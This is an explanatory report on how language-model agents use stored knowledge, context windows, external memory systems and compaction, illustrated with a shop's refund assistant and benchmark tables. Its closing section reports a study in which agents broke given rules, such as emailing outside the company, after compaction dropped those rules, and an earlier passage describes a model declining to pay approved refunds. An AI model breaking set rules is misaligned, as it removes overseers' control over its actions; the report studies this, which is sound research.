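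Several other models now have much lower rates on a newer version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11 percent. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, including Astra's 51 percent.

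The published figures also make it possible to work out how often a model was wrong across all questions. Subtracting the net score from the percentage correct gives the percentage wrong. These are rounded results for four models:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
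| GPT-5, high effort | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a false one. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but made less than a quarter as many false statements. Under the penalty formula, Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a false answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one. A writer who checks every fact might prefer Fable. The hallucination rate isn't enough to choose between models, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

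Better recall doesn't necessarily make a model abstain more. Gemini 3 Pro recalled more than Gemini 2.5 Pro in WikiProfile, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the same hallucination rate, 88 percent, for both. The questions have changed since then, but the fall to 11 percent or less in the Gemini 4 models is probably too large for the new questions alone to explain.

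A deployed model can often search for a fact it lacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may skip necessary searches and run unnecessary ones if it is poor at judging what it knows. If the refund assistant has to request a lookup but confidently guesses the cap instead, it never opens the note containing the right figure.

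## How reliably does a model use what is in its context window?

Once the right note is in the context window, the model still has to pick out the current cap from everything else there, which may include last month's cap, a long conversation and several documents on other subjects. Most language models do this through a calculation called attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step.

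### How attention works

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the key of each token so far, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it passes on. The model computes these keys and values from the text in front of it, so they are separate from the facts stored in its weights. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, gives the standard formula, which uses the same softmax as the choice of the next token:

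score_i = (q · k_i) / √d

share_i = e^(score_i) / (e^(score_1) + e^(score_2) + … + e^(score_t))

output = share_1 · v_1 + share_2 · v_2 + … + share_t · v_t

Here q is the current query, k_i and v_i are the key and value of token *i*, d is the length of each list, and t is the number of tokens so far. Softmax gives every token a share of attention greater than zero, so each irrelevant token takes a little attention away from the relevant ones.

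Suppose the token with the refund cap scores 10 points above every other token. Since e^10 is about 22,000, it gets as much attention as 22,000 other tokens combined. With 1,000 other tokens in the context, it gets 22,000/23,000, or about 96 percent, of the attention. With 1,000,000, it gets only about 2 percent, although its score hasn't changed.

Real models are more complex than this simplified case. They have many layers, each with several attention calculations, called heads, that run in parallel. One head may pick out the lines about refunds, and a later layer can then use that result. Training can also sharpen attention by widening the gap between scores. To keep a 96 percent share when the number of competitors grows from a thousand to a million, the gap has to rise by the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7, from 10 to 17. The example shows why long texts are harder, but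 tests are needed to measure how much harder for a particular model.

### Finding items in a long text

In the earliest popular test, called the needle in a haystack, researchers put one out-of-place sentence into a long text and ask the model about it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues varied the position of the relevant information and found that the models of that time used it less reliably when it was in the middle of the text than when it was near the beginning or end.

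In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) suggest that early text has an advantage because a token can only draw on the tokens before it, so the earlier a token appears, the more tokens it feeds into. They didn't look inside the models to confirm this, and their explanation doesn't account for why text near the end also did well.

A single odd sentence is easy to spot, so newer tests use several items that resemble each other. In OpenAI's MRCR v2, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user asks for the same thing several times, such as a poem about rain. The model must then reproduce one particular response, such as the third poem. The eight-needle version contains eight such requests, so the model has to distinguish the right poem from seven others on the same subject.

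OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch post of September 2026, gives these scores for the eight-needle version:

| Length of the text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

In the longer texts, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 26.2 to 3.7 points. The resulting average of 96.3 percent is hard to reconcile with a large weakness in the middle of the text. If the items were spread evenly, Astra would need to score about 89 percent in the middle third even if it made no mistakes in the first and last thirds.

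OpenAI made these measurements itself and reports the best result at any effort setting, so a product that runs the model at lower effort may do worse. It gives no scores for Claude or Gemini models on this test. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts, but he hadn't yet tried the model.

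Newer models don't always score higher. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic's model card that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2 percent on MRCR v2 at 256,000 tokens, compared with 91.9 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 79.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. He believes Opus 4.6 achieved its score with a very large amount of thinking, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, the drop may reflect how much work the model can put into a question more than it reflects the model's attention. A customer who switched models would see lower accuracy either way.

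The fall doesn't appear in Anthropic's other long-context test, GraphWalks, which requires the model to follow links scattered through a text. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of its four parts and was 1.8 points behind on the fourth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has sections on both MRCR and GraphWalks, but the one for Opus 4.8 (2026) covers only GraphWalks. There is a case for dropping MRCR, since few people fill a document with near-identical passages to mislead a model, but such passages also arise unintentionally, for example in successive versions of a contract or a year of changes to a price list.

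### When old values compete with new ones

Each unrelated token draws little attention because its key matches the query poorly. An outdated line about the refund cap draws much more because it differs from the current line only in its date and figure. If the current line scores 1 point above each outdated line, it gets 73 percent of the attention when there is one outdated line, 23 percent when there are nine and 3 percent when there are 99. In this simplified case, 99 outdated lines do almost as much harm as a million unrelated tokens did in the earlier example.

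In psychology, proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier makes it harder to recall something learned later. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a classic experiment on this effect for language models. The model reads a stream of updates to several categories in mixed order. For instance, "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock, then to Basquiat and finally to seascape, with changes to "tools" and "landform" in between. The model must then give the current value of each category, so the correct answer for visual art is "seascape". The full experiment had 46 categories with 3 to 400 updates each, and the instructions named the categories before and after the stream.

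Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log₁₀(updates per category)

Each tenfold increase in updates therefore lowers the score by about the same number of percentage points. With *b* at 40, for example, a model that scored 100 percent after 4 updates would score 60 percent after 40 and 20 percent after 400. The largest models declined more slowly and still did fairly well at 400 updates, while all but one of the models in the next size group fell to zero.

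Most wrong answers were older values of the same category. With few updates, models tended to return a value from just before the last one. As the number of updates grew, they returned values from further back, and with the most updates they also increasingly returned values that had never appeared in the stream.

To test whether the length of the text caused the errors, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, was nearly always right with two categories but less than 5 percent accurate with all 46. Length can't explain this difference, and the number of outdated values can't fully explain it, because both were the same in the two cases. Wang and Sun conclude that the reported categories compete for a limited capacity within the model. Asking for one or two current values at a time instead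 of a complete list may therefore help.

Simple instructions helped little. Telling the model to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the values given just before the instruction. When Wang and Sun asked models to state where the answer would be, the models correctly replied that it was at the end but were no more accurate afterwards. In three of four comparisons, models with thinking were also no more accurate than models without it.

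Inserting a made-up exchange in the middle of the stream did help. In it, a user asks for all the current values, an assistant answers, and the user starts a new batch. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. But the break works by reducing the influence of everything before it, including information that a real task may still need.

### Whether newer models still have this problem

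After Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, Chattaraj and Raj ran a similar test on 39 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They gave each model the same stream twice, asking once for the first value of every category and once for the latest. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94 to 3 percent for the latest value and from 94 to 25 percent for the first.

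They also gave each model a score for its whole accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. A model that was always right would score 100 · (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
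| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to think before answering, tied for the best score for first values but had one of the worst for latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 91 percent of the maximum for latest values. Wang and Sun had called limited resistance to interference an inherent property of transformers, the type of neural network behind all these models. The result for Opus 4.5 suggests that training or design can remove much of the problem, at least up to 300 values.

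The scores for individual models need some caution. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values, although GPT-5's accuracy fell to 38 percent at 300 values and o1's stayed at 100 percent. That shouldn't be possible if both scores measure the whole curve. Wang and Sun also found that larger models resisted interference better, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found no clear relationship between size and resistance for latest values. But Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and they list GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, the smallest version in that family, as the same size.

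The most worrying result for unsupervised use may be how uneven the failures were. With 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest values tended to be either above 85 percent or below 5 percent, depending on the random stream. A few successful trials would therefore be a poor guide to the next one. Across both kinds of question, more than 97 percent of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty. Over half the errors about latest values were older values from the right category. Unlike Wang and Sun, Chattaraj and Raj found almost no invented values, even under heavy load.

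Neither team tested a model released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on MRCR v2 are indirect evidence of progress, because that test also requires choosing among similar items. But it has eight such items, not 300, and performance in the interference experiments depended on the number of similar items. Interference may also depend on how a model is run. *When Context Changes* (2026), a paper on failures to use updated information, cites work by Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati reporting that quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, makes interference worse. A quantized copy of a model may therefore handle updates less well than the version its developer tested.

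Xie proposes changing the attention calculation. A small added network gives each entry in the context a retention score *r* between 0 and 1, using signs such as a later entry on the same subject. The model then adds 5 · ln(r) to the entry's attention score. An outdated entry with a retention score of 0.01 loses about 23 points, which reduces its attention weight by a factor of about ten billion. In Xie's experiment, accuracy was 97 percent at an interference depth of 10, while the five alternatives stayed below 18 percent. The test model had only 793,000 parameters, so the experiment shows that the idea can work but not that it would improve a commercial model. The method also depends on recognising which entries are out of date. If it treated one store's refund cap as an update to another store's, it would suppress a figure that was still valid.

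### Combining information from across a text

In many office tasks, no single passage contains the answer. To find out which suppliers were responsible for last month's refunds, an assistant might have to look up the product in each refund, the faulty part in each product and the supplier of each part. If it gets each lookup right 95 percent of the time, it will get all three right about 86 percent of the time (0.95³).

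GraphWalks is an artificial test of this kind of work. It fills the context window with a long list of one-way links between items named with random codes. In the "parents" task, the model must list every item that links directly to a given one. In the other task, breadth-first search, it must list the items a certain number of steps from a starting point, so it has to use the results of one search to begin the next.

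The measure is the F1 score, which counts both missing and wrong items against the model:

F1 = 2 · correct items / (items returned + items in the true answer)

If the true answer has 10 items and the model returns 10, of which 8 are correct, the F1 score is 16/20, or 80 percent. Anthropic reports these results for its own models and GPT-5.5:

| Task and length | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
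|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.8 was nearly perfect at finding direct links but lost 14 points on breadth-first search. At the longer length, even the direct task fell to 83 percent. So a model that can accept a million tokens may still miss a sizeable part of an answer spread across them. But the models are improving quickly. Breadth-first search at the longer length rose from 16 percent with Opus 4.6 (system card dated February 2026) to 68 percent with Opus 4.8 (May 2026).

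The figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI. Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded one prompt for its own models, so small differences between the two companies' scores may come from these changes. Outside researchers can't repeat the longer tests through Anthropic's public service, because the problems slightly exceed its limit of 1 million tokens.

Models are not always worse at combining information than at finding it. At 256,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 percent on MRCR v2, which tests finding, and 61.1 on breadth-first search, which tests combining. Opus 4.7 showed the opposite order, with 59.2 percent on MRCR v2 and 76.9 on breadth-first search. The two tests use different measures, so the gaps are only rough, but a good score on one is a poor guide to the other. A buyer would learn more from a trial on the task the model is meant to do.

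GraphWalks also doesn't test counting or adding, which a shop would need for a monthly total of refunds. If the refunds are in a spreadsheet or database, an agent can write a short program to select the right entries and add them, instead of relying on attention. The same program can look up the latest refund cap by date. A person can check the program once and reuse it every month. Emails are harder to handle this way because someone or something first has to work out which messages record a refund and which only discuss one.

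## How well do external memory systems work?

LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark for chat assistants, divides the work of an external memory system into indexing, retrieval and reading. Indexing happens before a question arrives, when the system decides what to record, stores it and replaces outdated notes. In retrieval, the system searches for notes relevant to the question, and in reading, the model uses them to answer.

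### The main designs

Memory systems differ mostly in how much they do during indexing.

| Design | What the system stores | What happens when a fact changes | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every conversation, word for word | The new conversation follows the old one | Everything, in order |
| Embedding search | Passages from past conversations | The new passage joins the old one | The few passages closest to the question |
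| Extracted facts | Short statements taken from conversations | The new statement overwrites the old one, if the system recognises both as the same fact | The statements that match the question |
| Running summary | One summary of everything so far | A model rewrites the summary | The whole summary |
| Notes the agent edits | Text files | The agent changes the file, if it decides to | The files, or the parts that the agent opens |

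Many products combine these approaches. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* lists Claude Code and OpenClaw as agents that keep lasting context in files. Mem0 and LangMem extract information from conversations, and Graphiti stores relationships that change over time.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether memory changes what an agent does, using its own versions of the first four designs. The agents handled retail customers, IT systems or a private person's calendar and email. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. A later session may change the amount. The session in which the agent has to pay the refund doesn't state the amount, and a program checks the shop's records to see whether the agent paid correctly.

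The pilot had 9,940 sessions, all with GPT-4.1-mini. A further 13,500 sessions compared GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the results of this larger comparison for tasks where a fact had changed. Each range covers all three models and all three kinds of work.

| Memory | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0–5% |
| Embedding search | 30–95% |
| Extracted facts | 70–100% |
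| Running summary | 80–100% |
| Full history | 100% |

Embedding search was the weakest and least predictable design. With it, GPT-4.1-mini completed 45, 90 and 75 percent of the retail tasks in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, completed 75 percent of them with embedding search and all of them with each of the other three designs. In the pilot, adding embedding search to a store of extracted facts made the results worse, because the search brought back old values that the store had already removed.

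Full history worked best here partly because each series had only four to six short sessions. It cost about twice as much per session as extracted facts on simple retail tasks, and the cost grows with every conversation. Even with the full history, the model completed only 60 percent of the pilot's retail tasks that required several facts at once.

The quality of the writing step can matter more than the choice of design. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, success on IT tasks with several facts fell from 100 to 40 percent, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught. Summaries, however, improved when a model wrote them. In each of the three kinds of work, success on tasks with changed facts was at most 15 percent with a crude version that cut off the text, and at least 70 percent with model-written summaries. A buyer who knows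 only that a product "uses summaries" therefore knows little about how well it will work.

### Why embedding search confuses old and new values

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives an example similar to the two refund notes, about the cyclist Peter Sagan. A memory store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later note, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user asks which team he plays for now.

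Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, standing for Sagan, playing for a team, Bora-Hansgrohe and TotalEnergies:

question = (1, 1, 0, 0)

old note = (1, 1, 1, 0)

new note = (1, 1, 0, 1)

The cosine formula gives both notes a similarity of 2 / (√2 · √3), or about 0.82. The user can't break the tie by naming the new team, because that is what the user wants to find out. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and small, incidental differences in wording determine which note comes first.

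Murshed tested embedding search on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and politicians' offices. The search ranked an outdated value first for 53 percent of the questions. A simple fix is for the harness to take the two closest notes and put the more recent one first. This raised the share of questions with a current value ranked first from 46 to 92.5 percent.

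However, 97 percent of searches still returned both a current and an outdated value among the top five notes. One of the two models that answered from these notes did worse after the repair than before. Murshed also compared two systems that put the same note first for every question. One of them had removed outdated notes, while the other kept them further down the list. When the notes showed no dates, keeping the outdated ones lowered the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points. Old values can therefore interfere with new ones even in a context of five notes, far fewer than in the experiments with hundreds of updates.

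### Sets of notes that a search can't return

Embedding search can also fail when a question needs several notes at once, because some combinations of notes can never be the top results. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, so that its direction is a point on a circle, and four notes lie around that circle in the order A, B, C, D. A question is also a point on the circle, and the two notes closest to it are always neighbours, such as A and B, so no question can make A and C the top two.

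A standard counting result in geometry gives the general limit. With *n* notes and embeddings of *d* numbers, the number of different sets that a search can return is at most:

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Here C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from n − 1. For four notes and two numbers, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, but four notes can form 16 sets, counting the empty set and the full one. Whenever *n* is greater than d + 1, some sets can't be retrieved. Better training can change which sets these are, but it can't eliminate them.

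Despite this limit, a search can still find a single note, and with long embeddings the sets of notes it can't return may be ones that nobody needs. The limit matters more for questions that combine conditions freely, such as which kettle refunds Ana approved in March. The harness can return more notes than necessary and let the model pick out the relevant ones, but this puts more irrelevant text in the model's context. The harness can also store names, products and dates as separate fields and filter on them exactly.

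### Replacing what has changed

Overwriting removes outdated notes before any search. In Murshed's test, a system that replaced the old note about a person or organisation with the new one returned the current value first for 97 percent of questions and never mixed old and new values in its results.

This worked because every note used the full name. People usually give a full name once and then shorten it, so Murshed repeated the test with shortened names in the later notes, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The system no longer linked the notes as versions of one fact, and its score fell to 17 percent. Matching names approximately when notes were written raised the score to 71 percent. Keeping every note and applying the same matching to the question gave a score of 83 percent, but left the old values in the store.

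A memory system that doesn't remove outdated notes can be worse than no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that had to pick the right way of using its tools for each type of task. Partway through, the right choices reversed without warning. During the reversal, the agent succeeded 21 percent of the time with a memory that only added notes and 31 percent of the time with no memory. The agent was a scripted program, so the result shows how outdated notes can cause harm but not how often a language model would follow them.

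Simple overwriting also scored 21 percent. The system stored only successful attempts, and as long as the old note led the agent into failure, it had no success with which to replace that note. Zhou and colleagues' own system scored 95 percent because it also learned from failures. It counts how often experience has confirmed a note (*s*) and contradicted it (*f*), and estimates the chance that the note still holds:

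q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system withdraws a note from the search if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A note with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to fall below that threshold, so the system also withdraws notes whose recent success rate is below 34 percent. It keeps withdrawn notes in an archive for later inspection.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which memory is worse than none. If *x* is the chance that the system retrieves an outdated note, *y* the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the gain from notes that are still correct, memory lowers success when:

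x · y > b

If the old refund cap turns up in 60 percent of requests and the assistant follows it in half of those, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points, and the memory is harmful unless its other notes raise accuracy by more than that. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, even the worst score for embedding search, 30 percent, was well above the score without memory, because the agents had almost no other way to get the figure. A stale note can do more harm to an assistant that could otherwise look up the current cap in an official record.

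### The risks of overwriting

A system that overwrites too readily destroys facts that are still true. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a long-running test of memory designs, one system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then overwrote it with a passing cold. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports that marking old versions as replaced raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on revised facts from 33 to 79 percent. But a cruder rule based only on each memory's address in the store wrongly retired 47 percent of the memories in a collection about one subject.

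A memory system can work better when it rewrites stored facts less often. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two versions of a system. The first rewrote a fact only when new information contradicted it, while the second also rewrote facts when new information extended them. The first made 301 rewrites and the second made 959, and the first did better on every measure.

Overwriting a memory also deletes its earlier value. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42 percent of questions about earlier values correctly. The shop might need those values to check whether a refund from last month was within the cap at the time. One solution is to keep the old value inside the new note, as in "The refund cap is 100 dollars; until Thursday it was 200." A system that did this in *Ground Truth First* answered 120 of 123 questions about changed facts correctly. On questions about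 past values, it got 79 of 81 right, compared with 72 for a system that stored separate dated versions and showed the replaced ones to the model.

Retrieval can be more accurate when the wording of a note makes clear which value applies. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) removed labels such as "outdated" from an earlier test, and the accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell by up to 14 points. The labels had inflated the test scores, but their effect also suggests that a working system should label old notes wherever it can.

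Repeated rewriting seems riskier for general lessons than for single facts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that condense their experience into advice for later tasks. Each rewrite builds on the last, so small errors accumulate, and a lesson may lose an important exception without anyone noticing. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had drawn its lessons from. Forbidding changes to existing lessons raised the score by 6.8 points, while hiding them from the model as it wrote new ones raised it by 26.8.

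### When the answer ignores the right note

An agent can retrieve the correct note and still fail to act on it. In the pilot, Mishra and Mishra found 55 sessions in which embedding search had put the latest value into the agent's context, and the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them (45 percent). With an earlier version that searched by keywords, the failure rate was 53 percent. Both figures are upper bounds, because the checking program sometimes missed a value that the agent had written in a different format. They also apply only to GPT-4.1-mini and to facts that had changed. When the old value appeared next to the new one, as it often did, the agent sometimes chose the old value, asked the user or averaged the two.

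*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of systems, using 13 configurations and 835 facts about 20 simulated users. It repeated the same questions as the conversation history grew. Depending on the fact, the questions were about its current value, an earlier value or how it had changed. The best system for current values fell from 70 percent accuracy early in the history to 45 percent near the end. By then, no system correctly answered more than 20 percent of the questions about how a fact had changed.

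To find out why the systems failed, Long and colleagues ran a simple embedding search for 300 of the questions. The search found the session containing the evidence for 279 questions and missed it for 21. Yet a memory system based on the same embedding model had answered only 59 of the 300 correctly. In 220 of its 241 failures, the simple search had found the right session.

Finding the right session is easier than selecting the relevant lines from it, so the model may not have seen the right sentence in all 220 cases. Long and colleagues treat the tenfold ratio as a rough indication that depends on the search method. When they gave the evidence directly to the answering model, it got 80 to 84 percent of the failed questions right, so much of the problem probably lies in how systems select and present what they find. Most configurations also used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, and a stronger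 model might need less help.

A memory system that declines to answer can seem careful when it has failed to use information in the user's history. Mem0 abstained on 99 percent of questions about things the user had never mentioned. But when a question contained a false statement about the user, Mem0 corrected the statement only 15 percent of the time and mostly abstained, although the history contained the information needed to correct it.

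### Months of changes

Most memory tests involve few changes to the facts being remembered. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85 percent of the questions in LongMemEval need evidence from no more than two sessions, and that a fact changes at most twice before the question about it. The paper introduces a benchmark, Memora, that simulates ten people's conversations with an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version has about 2,000 sessions per person and about 1,170 changes to memory, of which 18 percent are updates and 19 percent deletions.

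The score rewards current information and deducts points for outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required items that the answer includes, and F is the share of obsolete items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of obsolete items divided by the number of all items checked. If an answer lists all three required tasks but also one that the user has cancelled, P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.75. A test that checked only for the required items would give this answer full marks.

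The table shows scores out of 100 for three memory systems and for GPT-5.2 when given as much of the history as fitted in its context window. "Remembering" means recalling stored items, such as a to-do list, and "reasoning" means combining them, for example to work out what remains of a budget.

| System | Remembering, one week | Remembering, one quarter | Reasoning, one week | Reasoning, one quarter |
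|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 without a memory system | 25.3 | 23.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

A-Mem and LangMem had a large lead in remembering even though the memory systems used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, which is good evidence that a memory store can help. But the advantage shrank over time. Across the six memory systems in the study, the average deduction for outdated information grew by about 60 percent between the weekly and quarterly versions.

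Uddin and colleagues read 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best memory system for each type of task. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 errors in remembering and all 25 in reasoning. In MemTrace, the evidence was usually available, but each question there concerns one fact, whereas a question in the quarterly version of Memora draws on 28 sessions on average. Missing one session can make the answer wrong, as when a budget total leaves out an expense. A search that finds each session 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would find all 28 only about 24 percent of the time (0.95²⁸).

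### Conflicts without a single right answer

Overwriting assumes the newer statement is the correct one. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 541 cases where that assumption fails. A preference may depend on circumstances the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether a meal is with clients or family. A habit may keep changing, like a sleep schedule the user repeatedly adopts and abandons. Or two sources may disagree, as when someone reports a verbal exception to an insurer's written policy.

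The researchers gave five models all the relevant memories and graded their responses on five qualities, each from 0 to 4. The best model scored below 15 out of 20. Models were fairly good at noticing a conflict and describing it accurately, but worse at limiting their confidence and worst at asking the question that would resolve it. In cases involving changing habits, for example, they scored about 3.5 for sticking to the recorded facts and at most about 1 for matching their confidence to the evidence.

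A memory system can also drop one of two opposing claims before the model sees them, leaving the model no reason to doubt the other. Letta, a memory product, preserved the full conflict in 92 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for Mem0 and about 47 percent for A-Mem and MemOS.

Fixed rules such as "trust the latest" or "trust the majority" don't solve the problem. The majority rule produced a tie in 28 percent of the cases about circumstances. Yang and colleagues had better results when a model chose how to respond before writing the answer. The model could commit to one value, give conditional advice, ask a question, verify, postpone the decision or suggest a trial the user could reverse. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o all matched their actions to the evidence better this way, though Gemini's overall score hardly changed.

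For the refund assistant, the most important conflict may be about authority. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full history of the retail cases in which the agreed refund had changed. It completed only 75 percent of them, while the weaker models completed all. In the transcripts, it quoted the right amounts but declined to pay. The only record of approval was its own earlier messages confirming what the customer had said, so it asked for a supervisor. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but a shop might prefer a refusal to an assistant that lets customers raise their own refunds.

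## What is lost when a long task outgrows the context window?

An agent can also lose information during a single task. A task that lasts for hours may produce more text than the context window can hold. The harness then usually makes room by compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary. Anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the model's context.

### How compaction works

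Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, described the process for Claude models in May 2026:

1. The service counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when they pass a limit, 150,000 by default.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The service drops all the messages before the summary from later requests.
4. The model carries on with the task from the summary.

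The limit varies between products. An example in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets it at 200,000 tokens, while testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defaults to 90 percent of the context window.

The prompt for the summary largely determines what survives. By default, Anthropic asks the model for a summary that will "provide continuity so you can continue to make progress towards solving the task". The prompt mentions the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned, but not rules or permissions. OpenAI does ask for constraints and user preferences in the summary prompt in the public code of Codex, its coding agent. Developers who use Claude can write their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so a developer who asks only for rules would lose the request for next steps.

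Suppose the shop's manager tells the refund assistant at the start of the day that any refund above 100 dollars needs her approval. The assistant then handles several hundred claims for about 20 dollars each. A good summary of that work would list the finished claims, the customers who still have to reply and the next claim in the queue. The approval rule didn't affect any of the finished claims, so the summary seems complete without it. If the next claim is for 150 dollars and the assistant has only the summary to work from, it has no reason to ask for her approval.

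*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a general reason for such omissions. People and models tend to describe progress in positive terms, such as what is finished and what comes next, whereas a rule often concerns what not to do, when to stop or whose approval to get. Summaries can also lose exact file names, column names and the reasons for decisions, according to *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations*, a Duke University teaching page.

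A long task may go through compaction several times, and each new summary draws on the previous one. If a detail has probability *p* of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, its chance of surviving *n* of them is:

pⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a detail survives one compaction, is 0.9, the detail has a 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, chance of surviving five compactions and a 0.35 chance of surviving ten. To have a 95 percent chance of surviving five, it needs about a 99 percent chance each time. If the context limit is 150,000 tokens and each summary is 5,000 tokens, the fifth compaction comes after about 730,000 tokens of text. In practice, the chances probably aren't independent, since a rule with its own line in one summary may be easier to copy into the next than a vague half-sentence.

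### Rule-breaking before and after compaction

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how compaction affects whether agents follow rules. In each of nine tasks, an agent with simulated tools received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then worked through a long series of harmless steps before getting a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's last action, for instance by reading the address on the email.

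Seven models did each task three times under each condition. The table shows how often they broke the rule.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
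| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek's model broke rules in 16 of 27 runs after its context was compacted into a summary, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received the rules. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look routine, but the difference could be partly chance.

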